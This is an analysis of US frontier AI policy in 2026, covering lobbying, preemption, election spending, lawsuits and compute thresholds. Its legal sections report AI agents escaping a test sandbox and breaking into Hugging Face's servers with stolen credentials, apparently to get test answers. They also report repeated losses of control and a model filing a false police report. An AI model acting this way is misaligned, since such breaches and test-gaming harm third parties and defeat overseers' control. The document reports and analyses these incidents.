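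Zuckerberg opposes government review of finished models before their public release. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. He told Axios that he worries more about one government or company having too much control over AI than about the specific risks other people discuss.

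As an alternative, Zuckerberg would have developers share partly trained models with the government. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* explains that officials could then find and patch security holes while training continued. This useful idea would give defenders more time than a test just before release. But a partly trained model may lack abilities the finished one has, and officials who found something alarming would have no power to act on it. Zuckerberg would leave the decision on how to act to Meta, whose independent board would approve the criteria for safe release and could check whether each release met them.

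A one-month delay in releasing a model could matter commercially if the American lead is only a few weeks. But a developer can continue its research while a finished model waits for release, so the delay doesn't necessarily set the technology back by as much.

### Incident reports after the Hugging Face break-in

The June proposals predate the break-in at Hugging Face, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's proposed reporting rule clearly covers it. OpenAI asked for reports of incidents involving deployed models, but its agents were still in testing. Anthropic's definition largely follows SB 53's, so it is similarly unclear whether it covers the break-in, although it would include the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt.

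OpenAI then changed its position and now wants companies to promptly notify the victim in writing when a model gets around another organization's security during development or evaluation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential data. That rule would almost certainly have entitled Hugging Face to a notice. The change suggests that even developers who know their models in detail may not foresee which incidents a law needs to cover, which is a reason to let an agency update the definitions, as Anthropic proposes.

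### Reverse federalism

In March 2025, OpenAI wanted the federal government to protect developers from state rules on frontier security if they volunteered their models for federal testing. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes its proposal for "liability protections including preemption". Congress didn't pass such a law, and OpenAI now pursues what Lehane calls reverse federalism, in which large states pass similar laws that together work as a national standard. Under this approach, Congress then adopts that standard, adds a role for CAISI, and displaces state laws on the same risks.

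In an earlier essay, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed three things each state law should contain: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warned against "policy creep" beyond these and said that states shouldn't conduct highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks. By September, OpenAI was endorsing four more California bills, including one to designate organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and acknowledged that it had previously declined to endorse some of them.

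OpenAI is also investing in this strategy. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that the company is adding staff to work on state policy and that it influenced the California and New York laws. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the aim as state safety laws "that the industry can live with". Both reports are consistent with OpenAI sincerely wanting some regulation and also wanting to limit it. OpenAI gets closer to its national standard when a state copies California, and it has another reason to ask Congress to preempt state laws when a state goes much further.

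Anthropic's terms for preemption are much stricter than OpenAI's. If Congress enacted OpenAI's blueprint exactly, OpenAI would want the federal law to displace SB 53 and similar state laws. Anthropic would object because the law would give nobody outside the developer the power to block or deter a dangerous release, making it weaker than Anthropic's own framework. Even if Congress passed a law that Anthropic considered strong enough, Anthropic would want it to displace only state rules on the functions Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Developers could still be sued and held liable under state law, even if they had complied with the federal rules.

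### Trade associations and their members

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) makes the broadest case against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption by companies. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

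CCIA also opposes individual state bills. It testified against Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026, and in May asked the governor to veto it, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". The governor signed it. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Representative Lori Trahan's office quoted in July praising the FRONTIER Act.

Other associations, including TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce, share much of this program. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, supported the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that describes itself as center-left, lobbied against SB 53 that year. BSA, which represents business software companies including Microsoft, is more open to AI-specific rules, at least for particular uses. In 2023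 it asked Congress to require companies to assess the impact of high-risk AI.

Trade association membership complicates the frontier developers' positions. Google and Meta have long belonged to CCIA and NetChoice. This causes little difficulty for Meta, whose public position is close to theirs, but Google says it has supported state legislation requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. That doesn't directly conflict with CCIA's campaign in Connecticut, since Google also opposes new regulatory regimes for everyday AI. It conflicts more with the position of Chamber of Progress, which Google has helped fund and which opposed the leading example of a state frontier law. Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Even if that is true, a partner that disagrees can say so publicly or stop paying.

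A company's own lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than a trade association's, because the company can't attribute the position to other members. TechStory cites a Financial Times report that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon lobbied the Senate to approve the 2025 moratorium. At about the same time, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said publicly that guidance and regulation can help the field move faster. These positions are compatible if Microsoft wants a federal license and no state laws. But the moratorium would have removed the state laws without creating a license or any other federal rule for frontier models, so Microsoft would have gotten only the part that reduced its obligations.

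### Whether frontier rules protect incumbents

Many startups, open-weight developers and investors suspect that the leading laboratories want rules that will hold back competitors. Cohere has accused the laboratories of forming a cartel, and Zuckerberg's warning about centralization is a related complaint. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued for several years that regulation designed around large companies hurts what it calls "Little Tech". Cohere, Meta and the startups that Andreessen Horowitz funds all compete with at least one of the laboratories that want frontier rules.

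The usual reply is that the rules would exempt small companies. Lehane says they should apply only to a handful of rich laboratories and shouldn't entrench incumbents. Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so more models would exceed it, but a small company would have no duties even if it trained a large model.

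That answers the objection for startups but not for companies just below the leaders. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.1%. The smaller company is the more likely of the two to be an emerging competitor. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as revenue grows, or by paying for evaluations from a common fund to which the largest developers contribute most. Anthropic suggests pooled funding for evaluators, though mainly to keep them independent.

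Developers of open-weight models can't monitor every user or withdraw a model after release, because anyone can download the weights and run them. An order to restrict access to a model already in use, one of Anthropic's proposed remedies, would do very little in this case. Rules that work only if the developer controls access can therefore amount to a ban on open release, even if they don't mention it. Regulators also have more reason to test an open model before release, because it can't be withdrawn afterwards.

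Developers of closed models now say they want to avoid such a ban. OpenAI and Google signed statements supporting open-weight models this summer, and Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Zuckerberg also thinks restricting the open-source ecosystem would be a mistake, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. These statements give legislators no guidance on the difficult case, an open model that really is at the frontier.

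What incumbents ask for is some evidence of whether they want regulation mainly to keep rivals out. A company that only wanted protection would presumably seek a light rule that rivals found expensive, along with immunity for anyone who complied. Anthropic instead proposes that an agency be able to stop Anthropic's own releases and that compliance give no immunity. OpenAI asked for protection from liability in 2025 but now opposes blanket safe harbors. These positions make the simplest version of the suspicion less convincing, but they don't prove good motives, since an incumbent might accept a great deal of regulation to keep rivals out. The suspicion applies better to bodies in which the largest developers would help write the standards, such as Google's FARO.

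### Groups that want binding rules

The campaign group ARI would accept preemption only in a federal law that gives the government the final say on standards, doesn't let developers opt out, and sets a fair procedure for stopping a dangerous model. The law could then displace only state rules on the same narrow functions, and could not restrict lawsuits. If a bill failed any of these conditions, states would keep all of their authority over frontier AI. OpenAI's blueprint would fail because it includes no way to stop a release. Meta's approach would also fail.

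ARI's terms are very close to Anthropic's. Their documents share several almost identical sentences about preemption, so one group probably borrowed from the other or both used a common draft. Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024) reported that ARI's founders, the former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, wanted a group that did not represent industry. Carson later helped launch Public First, a political network with substantial support from Anthropic. This doesn't make ARI's arguments wrong, but a legislator who hears the same terms from both groups shouldn't treat them as two entirely independent opinions.

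ARI says that no private evaluator can substitute for government authority, while Anthropic would allow Congress to stop an agency from acting on its own view of the risk. ARI also complains that no existing proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, which would let the agency penalize a developer if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. But it is reasonable when applied to plans that only require a company to follow its own procedures.

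Encode, a campaign group that co-sponsored SB 53, has concentrated on the states. Nathan Calvin, one of its leaders and a frequent critic of OpenAI, supports the Illinois law, which requires audits, and told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has opposed each attempt by the Trump administration to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes EPIC's objections to the December 2025 executive order, the White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. The proposed statement treats a law like Colorado's as preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replies that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state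 law.

This argument is mainly about who may preempt state law, and it leaves Congress free to do so by statute. EPIC also objected to the substance of the White House framework, calling the proposals "light on protection", so whether it would accept a federal law probably depends on what the law required. Trahan now proposes including floor preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which should be easier for groups like EPIC to accept, but someone would still have to decide which state laws are stronger than the federal one. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than Congress but no audits, so it would work better to compare each duty separately than to compare whole statutes.

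### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the midterms. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, and later reports). Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards.

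| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit |
| New York's 12th District primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |

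Anthropic donated on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The restriction matters legally, but it may have little practical effect if the money pays for work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund. The Brockmans' donations came from them personally, not from OpenAI. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

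The largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores. The separate figures in the table come from a later report and add up to slightly more.

The race shows that a company's stated position can differ sharply from its executives' political spending. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had supported the RAISE Act, but its president had helped fund a network that spent millions against one of the law's authors. The result was not a clear victory for opponents of regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

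Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and reports that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost.

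A high overall win rate would be weak evidence of influence, since a committee can raise it by giving small amounts to candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks modeled themselves on. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races was spent backing candidates who lost.

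Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its own Republican candidates also did badly, and the Republican Party as a whole had a poor night. Voters were also angry about issues that have little to do with frontier safety, such as AI data centers, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Andrews had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Still, the money seems to have bought less than its donors hoped. Even before the vote, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

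## How general law has been applied to AI harms

In 2026, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs sued under existing statutes while companies and campaign groups argued over new ones. Most of these cases are at an early stage, so they are better evidence of what plaintiffs can plead than of what they can win. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of general law because a frontier developer was running the agents, nobody told the agents to attack another company, and no customer was involved.

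According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. The models escaped from the test environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days later, and announced it on 21 July.

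### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff has to prove only one. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody intended to defraud anyone. Courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair, but they often weigh its harm against its usefulness. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone lost money.

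The deception claim looks like the state's best one. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If the state can prove that OpenAI made specific assurances of this kind and that they were false, it doesn't have to show that anyone at the company meant the agents to hack Hugging Face. The federal hacking statute is hard to apply because it requires proof of intent.

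A law against deception depends on what a company chooses to say. A developer that never described its test security would have deceived nobody about it, however poor the security was. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, which an attorney general can compare with what the companies did.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. It must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the defendant must have created it or helped create it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. They had to pay into a fund to remove the hazard.

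Some courts reject nuisance claims about products because sellers don't control a product after they sell it. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court gave this as one reason for overturning an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. That defense would do little to help OpenAI, which hadn't sold the agents and was running them itself.

The state will have more trouble showing a danger to the public, not just to one company. It cites other incidents, including access to a foreign government's health database and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's systems. It also argues that a future incident could threaten almost anything that depends on a computer or an internet connection. A court can act against a threatened nuisance, but it will probably want evidence that the threat is serious and fairly likely.

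### What the state wants from the court

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026).

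The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss counted as one violation, 80 would cost $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Misleading statements could cost far more, because a court may count every communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. A false safety claim sent to a million Californians could in theory cost OpenAI $2.5 billion, so the penalties would depend more on how widely the company advertised its safety than on how much danger it created.

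An injunction could do more to prevent another break-in, but it would have to set out specific requirements. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. That decision doesn't bind California courts, but an order that simply required OpenAI to test its models safely would have the same problem. A useful order would have to specify how to isolate the agents, who must watch them and when to stop a test. A legislature or standards body would make much the same choices, but the order would apply to only one company.

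OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. Other developers have had similar failures. The Independent Tribune reports that Anthropic's models breached three companies' systems and that one of Meta's models hacked another company. These failures might help OpenAI defend against a claim of negligence, but they don't rebut a claim that it misled people.

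Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, so OpenAI can't criticize this suit for singling it out. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other things, that an Anthropic model made a false report to the Philadelphia police and that OpenAI didn't discover the Hugging Face attack until days afterward. If the nonprofits won, a single trial judge would write safety rules for five of the largest developers under a general statute on business practices.

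### What the state knew, and when

The complaint is good evidence for people who would rely on general law. California sued without an AI statute, within four months of OpenAI's announcement, and is asking for more than most AI statutes would allow. Other states also acted quickly. In an August letter published by Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), multiple states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes a demand by 15 Republican attorneys general that the company keep its documents and halt some high-risk cybersecurity tests.

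But all of this came after the break-in, and California says it still doesn't know the extent of the problem. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, the state learned the number of incidents but little about how serious they were. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. Either way, the state had no particular reason to send a subpoena before July.

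The state probably would not have learned more through SB 53, because it is doubtful that the break-in met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. KQED reports that the law also expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation, but the exclusion may be narrower. It applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

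The doubt over reporting helps explain why the title page of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. Some of SB 53's other duties seem closer to the state's allegations. The act requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements on any subject, so the state doesn't have to connect OpenAI's assurances to a possible catastrophe.

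A broader reporting duty would not necessarily have prevented the attack either. A separate lawsuit, described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet by this date |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal tool offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
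| 10 July | Agents begin using leaked Hugging Face credentials |

If a law had covered escapes from tests and required OpenAI to start counting on 5 July, a 15-day deadline like California's would have expired on 20 July, well after the break-in. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on 8 July. An official would then have had two days to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop.

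The public might have learned nothing in either case, because SB 53 requires a report only to the state. California does require a hacked company to notify people whose personal data is taken. Hugging Face could therefore have had to notify its users while OpenAI, whose agents did the hacking, did not.

### The suit under California's computer access law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI violated California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. LASST is suing on its own behalf, not for a class of victims, and isn't seeking damages.

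Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters he had no plans to sue. LASST therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets it treat a violation of the hacking statute as an unlawful business practice. Under that law, a private plaintiff, unlike the attorney general, must have lost money or property. To meet this requirement, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the break-in. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organization can sue if it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

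California's Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI acted on its own. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) presents LASST's case as a test of who is responsible when an agent ignores its guardrails. This provision is specific to AI, although the case mostly enforces existing law and is often described that way. It is also about the lightest AI-specific rule possible, because a developer that harms nobody has to do nothing to comply.

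The provision removes a defense, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that employees or officers knew what the agents were doing or were willfully blind to it. If OpenAI found a compromised tool on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, that would support the allegation, although restarting a test after an inadequate repair may be merely careless.

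LASST also argues that the agents themselves acted knowingly. It cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as out of scope and unethical. The law generally attributes to a company what its employees know while doing their jobs, but an AI agent isn't an employee. If a court attributed an agent's reasoning to its developer, developers would have a reason to keep fewer records of that reasoning, and those records are one of the main ways they catch agents misbehaving.

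Under Assembly Bill 316, a developer can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that someone else shares the blame. Meta, for example, says that Irregular, an outside company that evaluates the cybersecurity of Meta's models, accidentally gave one of them access to the internet.

LASST wants an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. The law already forbids this, so the order would mainly let a judge punish a further violation as contempt of court. An agent's accidental escape might not violate the order, which would cover only knowing access. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, still hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

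Hugging Face might struggle to recover its losses even if it sued. On 5 August a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's AI agents violated the federal hacking statute by covertly entering customers' accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling doesn't settle cases where nobody gave the instruction.

Negligence claims face a different problem, which is that courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income from the gas company when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its systems or data. But if its only losses were staff time and lost customers, a negligence claim might fail even if OpenAI had been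 careless.

### Federal subpoenas

The FTC is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices to investigate several developers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

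The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the agency can act before anyone is hurt. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency use this power against a hotel chain whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal guests' payment details. Applying it to the Hugging Face case would stretch it further, because OpenAI's own agents did the hacking, the immediate victim was a business, and it was unclear in July whether the agents had taken any customers' data.

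The FTC can demand documents from a company without first proving a violation, which partly addresses the complaint that regulators can't find out what happens inside AI labs. But it generally keeps investigations confidential, so if it closes a case, the public may never learn what it found. It also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order.

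Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. The company warns of unpredictable legal claims in its prospectus, but this doesn't show that it expects to lose, because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in case shareholders sue over an omission. Its uncertainty is still understandable, since general law requires a developer to take reasonable care and avoid misleading people but doesn't specify how thoroughly to isolate an agent during a test.

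General law can also require disclosure before any harm occurs. Securities law made Anthropic describe these risks to potential shareholders in its prospectus. But that law applies to companies that sell shares to the public, and the disclosures it requires cover what matters to investors, which may not include dangers to other people.

### Chatbots as products

Plaintiffs have made more progress in lawsuits over chatbots than in those over autonomous agents. The leading ruling came in a case over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

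Product liability helps a plaintiff like Garcia because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The plaintiff generally has to show that an unreasonably dangerous design or inadequate warnings caused the injury. But the doctrine traditionally applies to physical goods, and courts have often refused to treat words and ideas as products.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to verify users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to decide at that stage that the output was speech.

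The distinction between the app and its ideas is sensible but hard to apply to a chatbot. Age checks are clearly part of the design. A tendency to agree with a suicidal user also comes from how the company trained the model, but the user encounters it as words.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others. Settling spared the families a trial, but it also meant that no higher court would review Conway's ruling. A preliminary decision by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts, so the next plaintiff still has to argue that a chatbot is a product.

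States have also sued OpenAI under general law. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, seeking to hold Altman personally liable. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts, including two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls the product liability claims the most consequential. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging, among other things, that it hurts children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

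In September Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The injunction would be much stricter than SB 53, which doesn't let anyone stop a developer's work. Businesses that prefer general law because it is predictable and restrained should find the request worrying. A judge would have to decide whether a suit about a consumer product justifies restricting research on future models, and would have to define independent oversight without a statute to rely on.

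Claims are harder to win when a user hurts someone else. A company ordinarily has no duty to protect strangers from a customer's crimes unless it has a special relationship with the customer or the victim. California's Supreme Court created an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), which requires a therapist to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But therapists are trained to assess threats and see one patient at a time, while OpenAI has more than a billion users.

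OpenAI is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that OpenAI could have prevented it by telling the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. Much will depend on what the company knew in each case. If courts impose a duty to warn, they will also have to decide how closely a company must monitor private conversations, a question that legislators may be better placed to answer.

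Product liability has done more for chatbot users than any other part of general law, but it would probably do little about the break-in at Hugging Face. It applies to products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI was still testing its agents. For the same reason, it is of little use against other dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

| Harm | General law available | What it reached | What it missed |
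|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by agents during testing | Unfair competition, public nuisance, hacking and negligence law | Suits by California and nonprofits within months | Any warning beforehand; compensation, unless Hugging Face sues |
| Other losses of control | State and FTC subpoenas | OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents | Details of many incidents, according to California |
| Misleading claims about safety | Unfair competition law; the FTC's power over deception | California's complaint and an FTC investigation | Developers that make no specific claims |
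| Death or injury of a chatbot user | Product liability and negligence | The Character Technologies ruling and settlements | A precedent that binds other courts |
| Violence by a chatbot user | Negligence, product liability and public nuisance | Suits by a victim, Florida and British Columbia | A settled rule on when to warn the police |
| Danger from a model still in development | Injunctions | Florida's request to restrict OpenAI's development | Regular access to test results; agreed standards for a judge to apply |
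| Catastrophe | Negligence and public nuisance | Untested | Losses greater than the developer could pay |

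## Whether AI-specific rules can be well aimed, and what they cost

A statute that imposes duties in advance has to define frontier AI, but negligence law doesn't, because a court decides whether a defendant was careless after something has gone wrong. ICLE expects such definitions to catch harmless activity and miss real danger, and CCIA claims that displacing state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government. Both objections depend largely on numbers that anyone can check.

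### How a compute threshold works

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six multiplications or additions per fragment of training text for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) used on that fragment. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold.

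A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about four months if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $2 an hour per chip, it would cost about $140 million.

The number comes from an executive order of October 2023, in which President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. No known model had used that much. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold would apply only to much larger future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already used the number in SB 1047, and they used it again in SB 53.

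Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, defend compute as the best trigger for regulation then available. More compute generally means a more capable model, and it is hard to build a very capable model without using a lot of it. Developers can also usually tell before training whether they will cross the threshold. Wang and colleagues are more skeptical. They think that regulators resort to compute because general-purpose models have little else in common, and that compute is easy to measure but often a poor proxy for harm. Arnold and Bernardo partly agree, since they would use compute only as an initial filter and then test what the models above the threshold can do.

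### How quickly the line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to 1,324 scores that 179 AI models achieved on 38 benchmarks. The statistical model gives each AI model a single capability number, so AI models from different years can be compared.

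At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations after t years. For comparison, the last column uses the slower rate that earlier research found, roughly threefold a year.

| Years later | Operations needed (sixfold a year) | Cost of the training run at today's prices | Operations needed (threefold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million | 10^26 |
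| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $650,000 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The compute needed falls tenfold in about 15 months at the faster rate and about two years at the slower one. A legislature that reviewed its threshold every five years would be far too late at either rate.

The lower rows are less certain than the upper ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a technique that saves a lot at 10^26 operations may save little at 10^24. A single capability number also doesn't show differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The efficiency of training a model to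 help with virology could improve faster or slower than average.

How much this erosion matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to mark a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, it has to come down every year. If it is meant to mark the frontier, older capabilities can drop out of coverage as long as the newest models stay above it. California chose to mark the frontier, and the provision on updating SB 53, quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, aims the definition at developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

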